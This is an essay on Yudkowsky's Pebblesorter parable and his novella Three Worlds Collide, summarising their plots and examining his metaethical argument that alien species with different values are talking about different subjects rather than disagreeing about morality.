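# Pebblesorters, Babyeaters and Superhappies: fictional alien values in rationalist metaethics

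## The two stories and the theory behind them

Metaethics is the study of what moral words mean, what makes moral claims true if anything does, and how we could know. Someone doing ordinary ethics might ask whether it is wrong to eat meat, while someone doing metaethics asks what kind of claim that is and what would have to hold for it to be true. Moral realists think some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone values or believes. Moral relativists think moral claims are true or false only relative to the standards of some person, group or species, so "eating children is wrong" could be true for one species and false for another.

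Philosophers have often used invented peoples to argue about metaethics, since an imaginary species can have any values its inventor likes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and human reasoning, invented three such species in 2008 and 2009. The Pebblesorters care only about piling pebbles into heaps of the correct size. The Babyeaters eat most of their own children and consider this the essence of goodness. The Superhappies have abolished their own suffering and want to do the same for everyone else. Yudkowsky introduced all three on Overcoming Bias, a blog about errors in human reasoning that he then shared with the economist Robin Hanson. His posts later moved to the community site LessWrong, whose members call themselves rationalists and have argued about the aliens ever since.

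In the summer of 2008 Yudkowsky was using the blog to defend his own metaethical theory, the fixed-computation view. On this view "right" names the particular standard that human moral judgement tracks, whoever is being judged. The standard is a computation in roughly the sense that addition is one, with a definite answer that a brain may work out well or badly. Nobody can write the standard down in full, and people apply it imperfectly, so a whole society can be wrong about what is right and find out later. But the standard does not change when people's values do. If a pill made everybody love murder, murder would be just as wrong as before, because "right" as we use it now refers to the standard we have now, and the people who had taken the pill would be tracking something else. A mind that was never built to care about the standard could know every fact about what is right, make no logical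 error, and still do something different.

### The parable of the pebbles

Yudkowsky published *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* on 10 August 2008, among a run of drier posts on the same theme. The story is about a thousand words long and describes a species, with hardly any individual characters. The Pebblesorters want to create correct heaps and scatter incorrect ones. Their philosophers agree that pebbles are the meaning of life, and that the only good reason to eat, mate or take part in the economy is to sort more pebbles. Nobody knows how this passion began. Yudkowsky offers two guesses: a runaway process of sexual selection that started by accident a million years ago, or a work of art that more powerful minds made and then abandoned.

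The Pebblesorters cannot explain what makes a heap correct. They rely on intuition, which fails as the heaps get bigger. Their early civilisation mostly made small heaps of 23 or 29 pebbles. Three thousand years ago, the Great Leader Biko made a heap of 91 and proclaimed it correct, and his many admirers made more. Over the next few centuries, as Biko's followers lost power, the cleverest and best educated Pebblesorters came to feel that 91 was incorrect. The species eventually scattered every heap of 91, including Biko's original, which he had made from gemstones, each of a different type and colour. They did so with some regret, because a few of the heaps were great works of art.

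A worse quarrel, over heaps of 1957 pebbles, led two countries, Y'ha-nthlei and Y'not'ha-nthlei, into the planet's first nuclear war. It ended when a philosopher named At'gra'len'ley set a heap of 103 pebbles beside a heap of 19. This persuaded even Y'not'ha-nthlei, At'gra'len'ley's own country, to reluctantly give up building heaps of 1957, at least for the time being.

The hidden rule, which Yudkowsky never states in the parable, is that a correct heap contains a prime number of pebbles. A prime is a whole number greater than 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself, so a correct heap cannot be split into several equal smaller heaps of more than one pebble each. Heaps of 23 and 29 pass. Biko's heap of 91 fails because 91 = 7 × 13. The mistake is easy to make because 91 passes the tests that most people can do in their heads. It is odd, it does not end in 0 or 5, and its digits add up to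 10, so it is not divisible by 3. The heap disputed in the war had 1957 pebbles, and At'gra'len'ley displayed a heap of 19 and a heap of 103. Nineteen heaps of 103 make 1957, which proves that 1957 is not prime, and this proof convinced an audience who had no idea what a prime was.

The arithmetic also explains why the Pebblesorters agree about small heaps long before they agree about large ones. If *n* is the product of two smaller numbers, the lesser cannot exceed √*n*, so it is enough to test whether any prime up to √*n* divides *n*. For 91, the square root is about 9.5, which leaves four primes to try (2, 3, 5 and 7), and 7 divides it. For 1957, the square root is about 44.2, which leaves fourteen primes, from 2 up to 43. The eighth, 19, divides it, but someone working by feel would get lost well before reaching it.

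Readers of the blog had to work out the rule for themselves, and some did not. One commenter said they had missed it until another mentioned in passing that primes were the Pebblesorters' idea of good.

After the war, countries grew wary of endorsing or condemning any large heap in public. Some philosophers, the Heap Relativists, who seem to enjoy shocking people, went further and denied that there had ever been progress in pebble-sorting. They hold that opinion about heaps has wandered at random over time, and that it looks like progress only because every age condemns whatever in the past differed from itself. They think the continuing disagreement over large heaps shows that nothing makes 91 *really* incorrect, and that it was only in fashion once and later went out. Their opponents' standard reply is "But… 13!", which is a factor of 91. The Heap Relativists answer that finding "13!" persuasive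 is one more convention. They recommend their philosophy as a safeguard against another Great War, but most Pebblesorters regard it as a philosophy of despair.

In the last part of the parable the Pebblesorters are about to build self-improving artificial intelligences. The Heap Relativists advise against it. The machines will not be Pebblesorters, they say, and may form a culture with quite different ideas, perhaps even the idea that heaps of 8 are correct. The machines would be no righter or wronger than anyone else, but Pebblesorter civilisation forbids such heaps, so nobody should build the machines without strapping bombs to them, to force them to make heaps of 7 instead. (7 is prime; 8 is 2 × 2 × 2.)

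Most Pebblesorters find the warning absurd. They are sure that a superintelligence would immediately see which heaps were correct, and that a mind that approved of heaps of 8 would be too stupid to be dangerous. They apply the same argument to Biko. Suppose he had built an AI in his primitive era as an expected utility maximiser, a machine that always takes the action it predicts will score best on a fixed measure, and suppose his measure was the number of heaps of 91. They reason that once the machine had made itself clever enough, it would notice that the measure was wrong and rewrite its own code to prefer something sensible, like 101 or 103, which are both prime.

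The Pebblesorters also have evidence that smarter minds make better heaps. Richer and better educated civilisations now agree about heaps their ancestors fought over. Their nearest evolutionary cousins, the Pebpanzees, make heaps of 2 or 3 and occasionally an incorrect one of 9, while fish make no heaps at all. So the Pebblesorters continue as fast as they can, combining algorithms at random on big computers until something intelligent comes out. The parable ends with their reasoning: "Smarter minds equal smarter heaps. Why would that trend break?"

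### The novella and the Babyeaters

Less than six months later, Yudkowsky returned to alien values at much greater length in *Three Worlds Collide*, an eight-chapter novella that he began posting on Overcoming Bias on 30 January 2009. Notices from a 2013 rerun by LessWrong readers date the original posting of the fifth chapter to 3 February, the Normal Ending to 4 February and the True Ending to 5 February. Yudkowsky said he wrote the story to illustrate some points about "naturalistic metaethics" and other questions of rational conduct. A naturalistic theory explains morality without adding anything, such as a god or free-standing moral facts, to the world that science describes. When a reader complained that fiction did not suit the blog, he answered that people were asking him just then what sort of values aliens might have. By his own account, the novella was both widely popular and widely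 criticised.

The setting is a future in which artificial intelligence and nanotechnology never worked, but humanity survived and learned to travel faster than light. Ships travel through starlines, wormholes that appear near stars. The network is so tangled that no world anyone has reached lies within range of Earth's telescopes, and most colonies are a single jump from Earth. A starline leading out of one of these colonies, Huygens, has flared up without warning. A research ship, the *Impossible Possible World*, goes through and finds the debris of a nova and an alien ship that has also come to look at it.

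Lord Akon, an Administrator, commands the human ship, and most of his officers are known by their job titles: the Lord Pilot, the Lady Sensory, the Lord Programmer, the Ship's Engineer, the Xenopsychologist. The Master of Fandom proves useful because he reads the aliens' science fiction. The Ship's Confessor sits among them in a silver hood. Confessors guard sanity and give advice, but they have sworn never to lead or meddle in politics. The Confessor is the only person aboard who may use a stunner, and only on someone whose mind has broken down.

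The aliens send a huge amount of data and a short greeting. A translation program renders part of the greeting, with 70 per cent confidence, as "THEREFORE YOU EAT BABIES". The crew laugh at this, but after a day of going through the data they realise that the aliens do eat babies.

Yudkowsky explains the biology in *The Baby-Eating Aliens*, the opening chapter, mostly through the Xenopsychologist. The aliens' ancestors spawned hundreds of young in a season, as many fish do. When they were about as clever as chimpanzees, they began tending crystal, a kind of farming, and formed tribes to defend the crystal beds. Each tribe kept its young together in pens and could not feed them all. No parent had a reason to add fewer children to the pen, because adding more meant that more of its own survived. But the tribe raised more healthy young if the adults culled some and took better care of the rest.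 Evolution does not ordinarily favour sacrifice for a group of non-relatives, because cheats do better, but these tribes punished cheats. They treated a parent who hid a child, or was lenient with its own offspring during the cull, as human tribes treat traitors.

That was the species' first great group norm. As their societies became more complicated, the Babyeaters acquired honour, friendship and loyalty to the tribe, much as humans did, but these feelings developed from the emotions that already enforced the eating of children. Their word for "good" literally means "to eat children", and the same symbol means both "wrong" and "mercy". They have no concept of forgiveness, and the only reasons they can imagine for sparing a wrongdoer are alliance, manipulation, laziness and cowardice. This explains the odd greeting. Because the humans had not opened fire, the Babyeaters took them for decent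 people and presumed that they ate their babies.

"Preteens" would be a more accurate translation than "babies", because the young have full-sized brains by the age when the adults eat them. They talk, play, run away, and protest while they are being eaten. Perhaps one in a hundred survives. Their parents love them, and to the Babyeaters, overcoming that love is the whole point of the sacrifice. The species has long had the technology to alter itself to bear one child at a time, but has chosen not to use it.

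In other respects the Babyeaters are rather admirable. They have art and fiction, and they have had no wars since they finished adopting the scientific method, from which they got the idea that a large group of people could make a reasonable mistake and need not die for it. In their last war, the users of science killed everyone else. In most of their science fiction, the aliens also eat their children. In a few stories the aliens don't, and the heroes have to exterminate them as monsters.

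The human officers disagree about what to do. The Master of Fandom starts to say that one cannot impose human standards, and the Lady Sensory slaps him. The Lord Pilot points out that the Babyeaters kill ten times their adult population every year, and he wants to destroy the alien ship, go home, raise an army and rescue the children. The Engineer adds that a child's brain, which is made of hard crystal, survives in the parent's stomach and stays conscious for about a month, probably in great pain. But nobody can say what would happen after the rescue. The children would grow up wanting to eat their own children. The Xenopsychologist says that if the humans altered the species to bear one child at a time, the adults would loathe themselves, and it would be kinder to kill them.

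Akon refuses to fire. He thinks of the encounter as a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. The Babyeaters saw the humans first and did not shoot, even after they knew enough to work out that humans don't eat their children. The Confessor stops the quarrel before it turns into a mutiny, objecting that the Lord Pilot is declaring a crusade without having said what it is for.

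Meanwhile the Babyeaters have been composing a two-megabyte argument, in something like verse, to persuade humanity to eat its young. They try to rely on principles that any species would accept. They say that if humans bore hundreds of children and ate nearly all of them, stronger selection would make humanity evolve faster and last longer. They also quote human authorities on loyalty, sacrifice and population control, including Adolf Hitler, whose reputation they don't understand. The officers are not convinced, and they doubt that they could persuade the Babyeaters to stop. The Xenopsychologist points out that the Babyeaters were eating babies millions of years before they had heard of evolution.

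### The Superhappies and their offer

Then a third ship arrives, uglier and far more advanced than the other two. Its crew, the Superhappies, learned human languages in moments from the data that the humans had sent to the Babyeaters. They greet the humans with love, an offer of sex and some pornography they made themselves. Humans use DNA for genes and nerve impulses for thoughts, but the Superhappies use a single system for both. For them, sex and conversation are the same act, and talking to someone means sharing what they feel. They have crossed space hoping to do this with other minds, and their first spokesman breaks down in tears when he learns that humans cannot.

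Superhappies feel the suffering they learn about, so the suffering of the Babyeater children disables everyone on their ship except the Lady 3rd Kiritsugu and her two sisters, who take command. A *kiritsugu* carries on a tradition from the species' past, of people who suppressed their own happiness to become better at helping others. She and the Confessor immediately see each other as something like a counterpart and something like a heretic. She takes charge in an emergency, which is the one thing his order forbids, and she sees his refusal to take charge as a refusal to help.

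Speaking for her species, the Lady 3rd says that the Superhappies removed the causes of their own suffering when they acquired technology. They no longer permit bodily pain, embarrassment or romantic conflict, and they have no lying, crime or war. She says humanity had the same opportunity but left its pain in place. Since Superhappies share the pain they know about, the existence of human beings now hurts them, and she asks humanity to put this right. Akon objects that people choose to live as they do. She replies that human children have no such philosophy and only call for the pain to stop when they are hurt. She says her people will answer that call even if it takes 65,536 ships.

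Akon withdraws with the Confessor and asks whether humanity took a wrong turn. The Confessor tells him that neither species is evidence of that, because neither is asking the question that humans ask when they ask what they should do. He then lowers his hood and says he was once a violent thief. He is one of the few people still alive who were born on Earth before the drugs that stopped ageing, five centuries ago. He says his generation remembers too much disaster to be trusted with decisions. When their descendants made non-consensual sex legal, the older people were so appalled that they nearly tried to overthrow the government. Akon, who grew up under that law, does not understand why they were so upset.

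By the time the Superhappies return, the officers have worked out how far behind humans are. The Superhappies think between fifteen and thirty times as fast as humans, and the Lord Programmer estimates that they are about two hundred years ahead in human-equivalent thinking time. Their ship feeds on the nova debris and grows by 2 per cent an hour, so it can split in two every thirty-five hours. At that rate, if the debris lasted, one ship would become 65,536 in a little over three weeks.

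Akon asks what the Superhappies propose, and in *Three Worlds Decide*, the fifth chapter, the Lady 3rd lays out a compromise. The idea is to merge the values of the three species until each finds the result acceptable, and to compensate everyone for every change. These are her terms:

| Species | What it must change | What it gets in return |
|---|---|---|
| Babyeaters | Their young will not become self-aware until after the age at which adults eat them, though they may still run, scream and make simple objections. The adults also give up bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles. | Humans and Superhappies adopt the Babyeaters' central value: both will bear extra infants and eat most of them just before they become sentient. |
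| Humans | They give up bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles, and take up eating infants that are not yet sentient. | The Superhappies learn to make art that humans enjoy and acquire a sense of humour. Humans also gain the Superhappies' shared feeling, which should deepen what they call love. |
| Superhappies | They come to want pleasure of more complicated kinds, provided the total does not fall by much, and they too take up eating pre-sentient infants. They still will not lie. | The suffering that they share with the other two species ends, and they can have sex with humans by mechanical means, which they greatly desire. |

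She expects the Babyeaters to refuse, in which case her people will impose the changes by force. She hopes humans will be more reasonable.

The Lord Pilot says no, and the Xenopsychologist says very quietly that she does not think "no" was among the options. Akon remarks that the Superhappies have offered humanity more than humanity was going to offer the Babyeaters, whom none of the humans had thought to compensate. His crew's best plan had been to sterilise or imprison the adult Babyeaters and alter the children's minds.

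The Engineer then reports that one physical constant is ten orders of magnitude larger in the Babyeaters' figures than in the human ones. The constant governs how strongly the force behind the starlines acts on atomic nuclei. He has tested it on the ship's own drive, and the Babyeaters' value is correct. Human physicists must have falsified the number long ago to hide the fact that any ship with a medium-sized stardrive can make a star explode. An exploding star also destroys its starlines, so the crew could cut off the Superhappies' route to humanity by destroying the star where the three ships have met, though they would die doing it.

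The officers are relieved for about a minute. Then Akon points out that the Superhappies would have no route to the Babyeaters either, and that the children would go on dying indefinitely. He tells the Lady 3rd that he is inclined to accept her offer. She asks whether he is allied with the Babyeater ship. He says no without thinking, and the Superhappies destroy it. She tells him they will deal with the Babyeaters first, which may take several weeks, and then with humanity. As her ship leaves and Akon orders his own crew home, the Lord Pilot screams and lunges. The Confessor is standing behind the Lord Pilot's target with his stunner, and the chapter ends as the Confessor's arm swings out.

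### The two endings

Yudkowsky stopped there for a day and set his readers a puzzle. He listed two ways for the sentence to continue. In one, the Confessor stuns the Lord Pilot. He left the other blank and said it would become the True Ending only if somebody suggested it in the comments before he posted the next chapter. Otherwise, the Lord Pilot ending would be the true one. He explained that he had written one ending, noticed another possibility and written that too. Readers would get the same three remaining chapters either way and could only affect which ending had "actually happened". He took the device from visual novels, computer games told mostly in text, whose storylines often have two endings with labels such as "Normal" and "True".

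Readers quickly posted guesses. One suggested that the Confessor knock out everyone in the room and blow up the sun to block the way to Earth. Others wanted to bargain with the Superhappies by threatening to explode a star. Another reader equated accepting the offer with cooperation and concluded that the correct way to defect was to destroy Huygens. These guesses were enough to make the blank option the True Ending.

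In the Normal Ending, the Confessor stuns the Lord Pilot, Akon's decision stands, and humanity accepts the bargain. Weeks later, crowds fill the streets of Earth, waiting for the Superhappy ships. A quarter of the *Impossible*'s crew have killed themselves since learning the terms, and the government will not publish figures for Earth. Many parents have also killed their children, though Akon reflects that the children would not have been so afraid of a world without pain. Nobody has told the Superhappies, because they would try to stop it. Their ships, once ugly, are now made of shifting iridescent crystal that both humans and Babyeaters would find beautiful, because the Superhappies have already begun to keep their side of the agreement. Akon steps into a capsule, pinches his arm hard to feel pain for the last time, and weeps. The chapter ends with the line "And he lived happily ever after."

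In the True Ending, the Confessor stuns Akon. He admits that Akon was sane, but Akon was also an honest man who would have kept his word, and the Confessor could not allow that. He gives up his office and takes command, and the Master of Fandom addresses him as *kiritsugu*. The ship races to the Huygens colony to blow up its star. This would cut the Superhappies off from Earth but leave the system with the nova intact, so they could still reach the Babyeaters.

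The crew warn Huygens's fifteen billion people through the prediction markets, where traders bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. They bet nearly everything they own that the starline to Earth will become impassable in three hours and forty-one minutes, and that everyone still in the system will die within half an hour after that. In the contract's text, they also urge anyone with a starship to fill it with children and leave. The President of the colony's clearinghouse calls the ship and says she cannot get even ten per cent of the planet's children out in that time, whereas eight hours would be enough to bring ships from Earth and save everyone. She demands nine hours and threatens to have the *Impossible* destroyed if she doesn't get them. Nobody on the ship answers, and as she repeats the threat her own Confessor stuns her, judging that she has lost her reason with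 the whole species at stake. The evacuation continues for as long as it can. The Lord Pilot ends the ship's final report by shouting, "To live, and occasionally be unhappy!"

The epilogue, "Atonement", covers the nine minutes between the explosion of the star and the arrival of the blast. Ships full of children are still waiting where the starline used to be, having arrived seconds too late. The officers make bad jokes about which assets hold their value when the market will last only nine more minutes. Then the former Confessor tells them that when he was seventeen he raped and murdered a girl, and that he enjoyed it. He wonders whether what he is doing now finally makes up for that. When the Engineer, who was born on Huygens, reminds him that they have just killed fifteen billion people, he agrees and calls that "the amusing part".

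The Lady Sensory suggests to the Engineer that he need not suffer through the remaining time, since the former Confessor could stun him and he would never wake. He refuses, saying that if hurting is that much of a crime, then the Superhappies are right. Just before the blast reaches them, the Master of Fandom asks the old man whether his life is now complete and he can die without regrets. He laughs, and the others laugh with him. He starts to tell the Master not to be ridiculous, but the light arrives and the novella ends mid-word.

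## The author's reading: the aliens are not talking about right and wrong

Yudkowsky thinks the Pebblesorters and the Babyeaters are talking about something other than right and wrong, so he does not think they are mistaken about it. The Pebblesorters want to know which heaps are prime, the Babyeaters want to know what leads to eating children, and humans want to know what is right. All three questions have true answers, and those answers do not contradict each other.

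He worked this out in posts in August 2008 that repeatedly discussed the parable. LessWrong readers who later reran the series date *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* to 10 August (the same day as the parable), *Hot Air Doesn't Disagree* to 16 August and *Mirrors and Paintings* to 23 August. After the novella, he returned to the subject in comments replying to readers who took him for a relativist.

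### What it takes to disagree

Yudkowsky says that two people disagree only if they are talking about the same thing and it is possible to be wrong about that thing. He was replying to the philosopher Richard Chappell, who had objected that Yudkowsky's theory could not make sense of an ordinary argument about abortion. If Bob's "wrong" only means "forbidden by Bob's morality", Chappell argued, then Bob can hardly be mistaken, and Sally does not contradict him when she says that abortion is fine.

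Yudkowsky answered that Bob's morality is more like a short program with a very long output than a list of verdicts in his head. One Turing machine (an idealised computer) with only six internal states and two symbols prints more than 10¹⁴³⁹ ones before it stops, which nobody could guess by glancing at its rules. Bob may have false beliefs about what a fetus can feel, or be confused about what makes something a person. He may have given up the Christianity he grew up with and still let it influence his judgment without noticing. So Bob can be wrong about what his own standard implies, and if Sally shares the standard, she can tell him so.

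Among themselves, the Pebblesorters meet both conditions. Biko was wrong about 91, and one side was wrong in the war over 1957. A human with a calculator could have settled either dispute. But a human who lays 91 pebbles along a garden path is not agreeing with Biko, because the human was not trying to make a prime heap. Yudkowsky's own example is a pair of machines, one that makes as many paperclips as it can and one that makes pencils. They behave differently, but neither is making a mistake that the other could correct.

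The commenter Tim Tyler suggested that a fox and a rabbit disagree about whether the rabbit should be in the fox's stomach. In *Hot Air Doesn't Disagree*, Yudkowsky replied that by this measure rocks agree with us, since we also fall off cliffs, while hot air disagrees because it rises. A rabbit eats grass without any view about whether it should. He argued that a system's behaviour rarely tells you anything about what agents should do, and he treated the Pebblesorters as he did the rabbit: "They just sort pebbles into prime-numbered heaps."

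The comparison with hot air is a bit unfair to the Pebblesorters, who argue and sometimes change their minds for excellent reasons. Since they do reason, Yudkowsky's case has to rest on what they reason about. Tyler made a related reply under the post. If the fox and the rabbit were replaced with two alien races, he said, they would have real arguments about who ought to get which resources, much like human arguments over borders and oil. He also expected the Pebblesorters to acquire some moral habits as a means to larger heaps, since large-scale mining takes cooperation. Yudkowsky's position is compatible with both points, because humans and Pebblesorters could fight or haggle over a quarry while agreeing about which heaps are prime and about what is right.

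Yudkowsky made the point most bluntly in a comment on *Strong moral realism, meta-ethics and pseudo-questions*, a post by the LessWrong member Roko. The post discussed the idea that nearly all beings with enough computing power and accurate science would agree on how the universe ought to be, and included a diagram in which humans and Babyeaters held different views of one subject. Yudkowsky replied that there were two subjects, and that the translation programs were wrong to use "morality" for both. "Morality is about how to save babies, not eat them," he wrote. He expected that with a correct translation, Babyeaters would agree with humans about what is moral, humans would agree with Babyeaters about what is "babyeating", and both would agree that different facts move them.

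On Yudkowsky's view, "good" is a bad translation of the Babyeaters' word, because a human who calls an act good does not mean that it involves eating babies. This is an odd position for the person who invented the Babyeaters' vocabulary. Readers naturally pair the two words, as Carlsmith does in *Deep atheism and AI risk*, and the pairing is a reasonable account of which word plays the same role in Babyeater life.

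### A heap of 7, a heap of 9 and an eaten child

Yudkowsky put a "p-" in front of the Pebblesorters' words to keep the subjects apart. Pebblesorters p-should split a heap of 38 into two heaps of 19, and doing so is not p-arbitrary, since 19 is prime and 38 is not. It is arbitrary in our sense of the word, because we would expect a reason for doing it and there isn't one.

Programmers have a similar device, the namespace, which works like a surname. It lets two programs each have a function called `should` without the names colliding. `Pebblesorter::should` and plain `should` are different functions, and a programmer who learned what one returned would know nothing about the other. A reader commenting on *An attempt in layman's language to explain the metaethics* used slightly different notation, a function V that takes a species and returns what that species values: Christmas spirit for elves,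 primality for Pebblesorters, morality for humans. In this notation, "morality" is the name of V's output for humans, not of V itself.

With the words separated, each species can speak truly about the same three things:

| Speaker | A heap of 7 | A heap of 9 | A child whom an adult has eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pebblesorter | Correct, because 7 is prime. | Incorrect, because 9 is 3 × 3. | Neither correct nor incorrect, since a child is not a heap. At most, there is one fewer to sort pebbles. |
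| Babyeater | Neither good nor bad, since no one has eaten a child. | The same. | "Good", in the sense of their word. |
| Human | Prime, and morally indifferent. | Not prime, and morally indifferent. | Wrong. |

The entries in the table don't contradict each other. Those in the last column seem to conflict only if the reader assumes that "good" and "wrong" belong to the same scale. The Babyeater means that the adult did what their custom of eating children calls for, and no human would deny that.

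On Yudkowsky's view, humans can still say that the Babyeaters should stop, that the children's deaths are a horror, and that other people ought to prevent them if they can. He even writes that Clippy, an imaginary paperclip-making machine, should give up paperclips and turn itself into an AI that is good for people, though no argument would ever persuade it to. He also holds that humans are better than Pebblesorters because humans care about sentient lives, and he readily agrees that Pebblesorters are p-better than humans because they care about heaps.

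If Yudkowsky is right, a human cannot say that the Babyeaters have made a mistake in their moral reasoning, or that they would stop eating children if they thought harder about morality. This makes it awkward to blame them. People usually blame someone for ignoring a reason that ought to have moved them, and the Babyeaters were never going to care about the moral reasons against eating children.

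### Where values come from and what makes things right

Yudkowsky accepts that human values have a history and that the history could have gone another way. He expects that humans are the only creatures for an enormous distance who are made to do what is right. Some other species, perhaps even most, may do some right things, because compassion grows out of the logic of cooperation and may be common. He suspects laughter is much rarer. None of this bothers him, because he thinks people run together two quite different claims:

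- If our history had been different, we would have wanted to eat children.
- If our history had been different, eating children would have been right.

He can grant the first but denies the second because, as with the murder pill, the word "right" in it still has our meaning. The same holds for numbers. If English speakers had used "seven" for the number of legs on a spider, they would have been correct to say "seven is not prime", but 7 would still have been prime.

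The word "because" often leads people from one claim to the other, since it can introduce either a causal explanation or a justification. A causal explanation of why somebody saved a baby would involve natural selection, upbringing and the state of a brain. In the thread under Roko's post, Yudkowsky instead gave a justification: "Because children shouldn't die, they should live and be happy and have fun." He pointed out that this does not mention humans. If his justification had included a fact about what humans want, he would have had to accept that eating babies would be right if people wanted to, which is what he takes relativists to believe.

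In a later essay, *By Which It May Be Judged*, he made the same argument with apples, in answer to a scene by the novelist Terry Pratchett about whether there is any rightness in the universe. If a heap of 2 apples and a heap of 3 are on a table, their product is 6, but nobody who ground up the table, or the whole universe, would find a 6 in the dust. When we judge the world, he says, we compare it with something like that 6. No Stone Tablet of rightness exists anywhere, and he thinks our ordinary moral intuitions are against having one. If the tablet recommended murder, most people would conclude that something was wrong with the tablet. He draws this lesson from the Euthyphro dilemma, Plato's question whether the gods love what is good because it is good, or whether it is good because they love it.

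Both ways of talking condemn the same acts, but the distinction matters for Yudkowsky's proposal of coherent extrapolated volition, the subject of *Mirrors and Paintings*. Under this proposal, a machine would study human brains and work out morality from them, because no one is clever enough to program it by hand. If the machine takes "right" to mean "whatever human brains want", it can rewrite the brains to want something easy to supply, supply that, and count the job as done. If it treats brains as evidence about a fixed standard, rewriting them achieves nothing. By the same reasoning, a Babyeater who studied Babyeater brains would learn a lot about babyeating but nothing about what is right. One of Yudkowsky's sharpest critics in Roko's thread conceded this outright.

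A commenter called Caledonian had another complaint, that Yudkowsky was drawing the target around the place where the arrow had landed. Evolution was never aiming at rightness, yet by good fortune it produced a species that cares about it. Yudkowsky said he had already made this point himself. He calls it a moral miracle but not a causal one. Judged by the human standard, a species that has that standard looks fortunate, but there is no coincidence to explain, because the people who gave the word "right" its meaning already cared about what it refers to. This does remove the coincidence, but it also means that any species could call itself fortunate by its own standard.

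### Whether "should" works this way

Many readers told Yudkowsky that this was not how people use "should". One said, correctly, that "The Pebblesorters should avoid making piles of 1,001 stones" makes perfect sense. (1,001 is not prime; it is 7 × 11 × 13.) Others pointed out that English speakers constantly use "should" relative to a local custom, as in "you should not put your elbows on the table", or to a person's aims, as when someone advises a robber to wear a mask.

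He did not object to a "should" of advice, provided that people kept it separate from "right", "good" and "ought". For what an agent would choose if it knew more and thought better, he preferred "would-want", and he was happy to discuss what it was rational for Clippy to do. He worried that when people use the moral word for everybody, they begin to picture one subject on which humans and aliens hold different opinions, and could easily conclude that all such opinions are arbitrary. He compared this with truth. If some group used "true" to mean "recorded in the Koran", nobody would conclude that truth varies from place to place. They would say "recorded in the Koran" for what the group meant and keep "true" for what is true. He also suggested forbidding the word "right" and its synonyms and making each side say what it means without them. He thought the apparent dispute with the aliens would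 then disappear.

He turned down a reader's friendly amendment for the same reason. The reader wanted to write Should(human), Should(Krikkit) and so on, with plain "should" as shorthand for the human version. (The Krikkit in this example are aliens who feel they must kill everyone else for the sake of the universe's artistic cohesion.) The brackets suggest that should-ness is a single thing that takes a different value for each species, which is how a relativist would put it.

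This is sensible advice about vocabulary. But Yudkowsky also meant it to describe what people already mean, and neither side had much evidence about that. One commenter asked the three nearest people whether "volcanoes shouldn't kill people" is true, false or neither. One said true and two said neither.

A commenter under *Strong moral realism, meta-ethics and pseudo-questions* made a better objection by rewriting the translation argument with Spaniards in place of Babyeaters. In the parody, everyone knows that morality is about protecting freedom, so software that translates the Spanish word *ética* as "ethics" has made a mistake, since the Spaniards are really talking about honouring family duty. This is absurd, because *ética* just means "ethics". The commenter then dropped the foreign language and gave the argument to someone who rejects abolitionism, who says that he and the abolitionists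 do not disagree about morality, because the abolitionists are only discussing abolitionism. The philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons develop the same worry more carefully in Moral Twin Earth, a thought experiment about people whose moral words play the role ours do but track different properties.

Yudkowsky replies to the case of the abolitionists by presuming that other humans are asking the same moral question he is. He does so partly out of courtesy and partly because humans share so many motives and might share more if they knew everything and had reflected on it. He thinks it is extreme to say that you and another person have nothing to argue about. Even a psychopath would share our standard, he says, if he would choose, when fully informed, to take a pill that cured him. So the opponent of abolition probably has the same standard as the abolitionist and has applied it badly.

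But this makes the argument depend on a test that nobody can run. Two speakers share a subject if enough knowledge and reflection would lead them to agree, and we have to guess whether it would. The guess is easy for paperclip machines, but it is harder for the Babyeaters than Yudkowsky makes it sound, because he gave them honour, friendship and tolerance of reasonable mistakes. One commenter doubted that the Babyeaters' way of thinking about ethics differed from hers much more than Yudkowsky's did. She compared herself and Yudkowsky to travellers who had reached the same city by bicycle and by dirigible, and the Babyeaters to travellers who had reached a different city by kayak.

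The same thread contains a harder case, a winged species called the Zaee that a reader had invented for a role-playing game. Zaee children can fly from an early age. The Zaee think it wrong for a birth mother to go on raising her child once the child is ready to fly, so she finds another family for it. They readily admit that this has no bearing on humans, whose children can't fly, and in most other ways they are like us. Yudkowsky's account doesn't settle whether the Zaee are talking about morality. He allows for some overlap with aliens but doesn't say how much overlap two species need to be asking the same question. If subject matter comes in degrees, then whether aliens are "talking about something else" must also be a matter of degree.

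### The same speech from a Pebblesorter

Other readers accepted his use of the words but complained that it did not help. In 2008 one of them observed that everything he had said was "entirely symmetric". His speech reads just as well with the Pebblesorters' terms in place of his own. A Pebblesorter could say that its people sort pebbles because the heaps are correct, not because sorting is in their nature, and that humans find heaps pointless only in a human sense of "pointless", which hardly matters. In the Pebblesorters' own code, plain `should` is the function about primes, and the human function is the one that needs a qualified name.

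Yudkowsky had already written most of this speech for the Pebblesorters. In his version, they choose their perspective "not merely because it is theirs" but because it is p-right. He saw no threat in the symmetry, because both speeches are true. It would be a threat if their speech contradicted ours, or if both sides had to satisfy some neutral judge. His example is a pie that five people find in the woods. One of them, Dennis, insists that it is fair for him to have all of it, and no argument will change his mind, but it is still fair for each person to get a fifth. "Fair" cannot just mean "what everyone can be persuaded to call fair", because then there would be nothing in particular to persuade them of.

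Roko had once tried to supply the neutral judge by proposing that we adopt as our ultimate goals whatever most agents, of any kind, would find useful as a means. He thought this was more objective than a list of things that humans happen to like. Yudkowsky objected that nearly every agent finds it useful to get around, so by this rule Roko ought to spend his life driving a car with no destination. Worse, the rule fails its own test, because most possible minds would not care what most agents do. Roko was moved by "most agents do this" much as a Pebblesorter is moved by "13 and 7!", the factors of Biko's heap. Both ask a question that has an objective answer, without noticing that they could have asked other questions.

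This is a good answer to anyone who wants a standard independent of any point of view, but it is less helpful to someone who wonders why they should care about the human standard in particular. On Yudkowsky's view, the answer to "Should I do what I should?" is yes, judged by our own standard. A Pebblesorter who asks the matching question also gets a yes. One reader called this a very small circle and said that people outside it have no reason to step in. Yudkowsky agrees about the people outside, but he thinks that those inside have excellent reasons, including the happiness of children, and that these are better than any mysterious force that could compel every mind.

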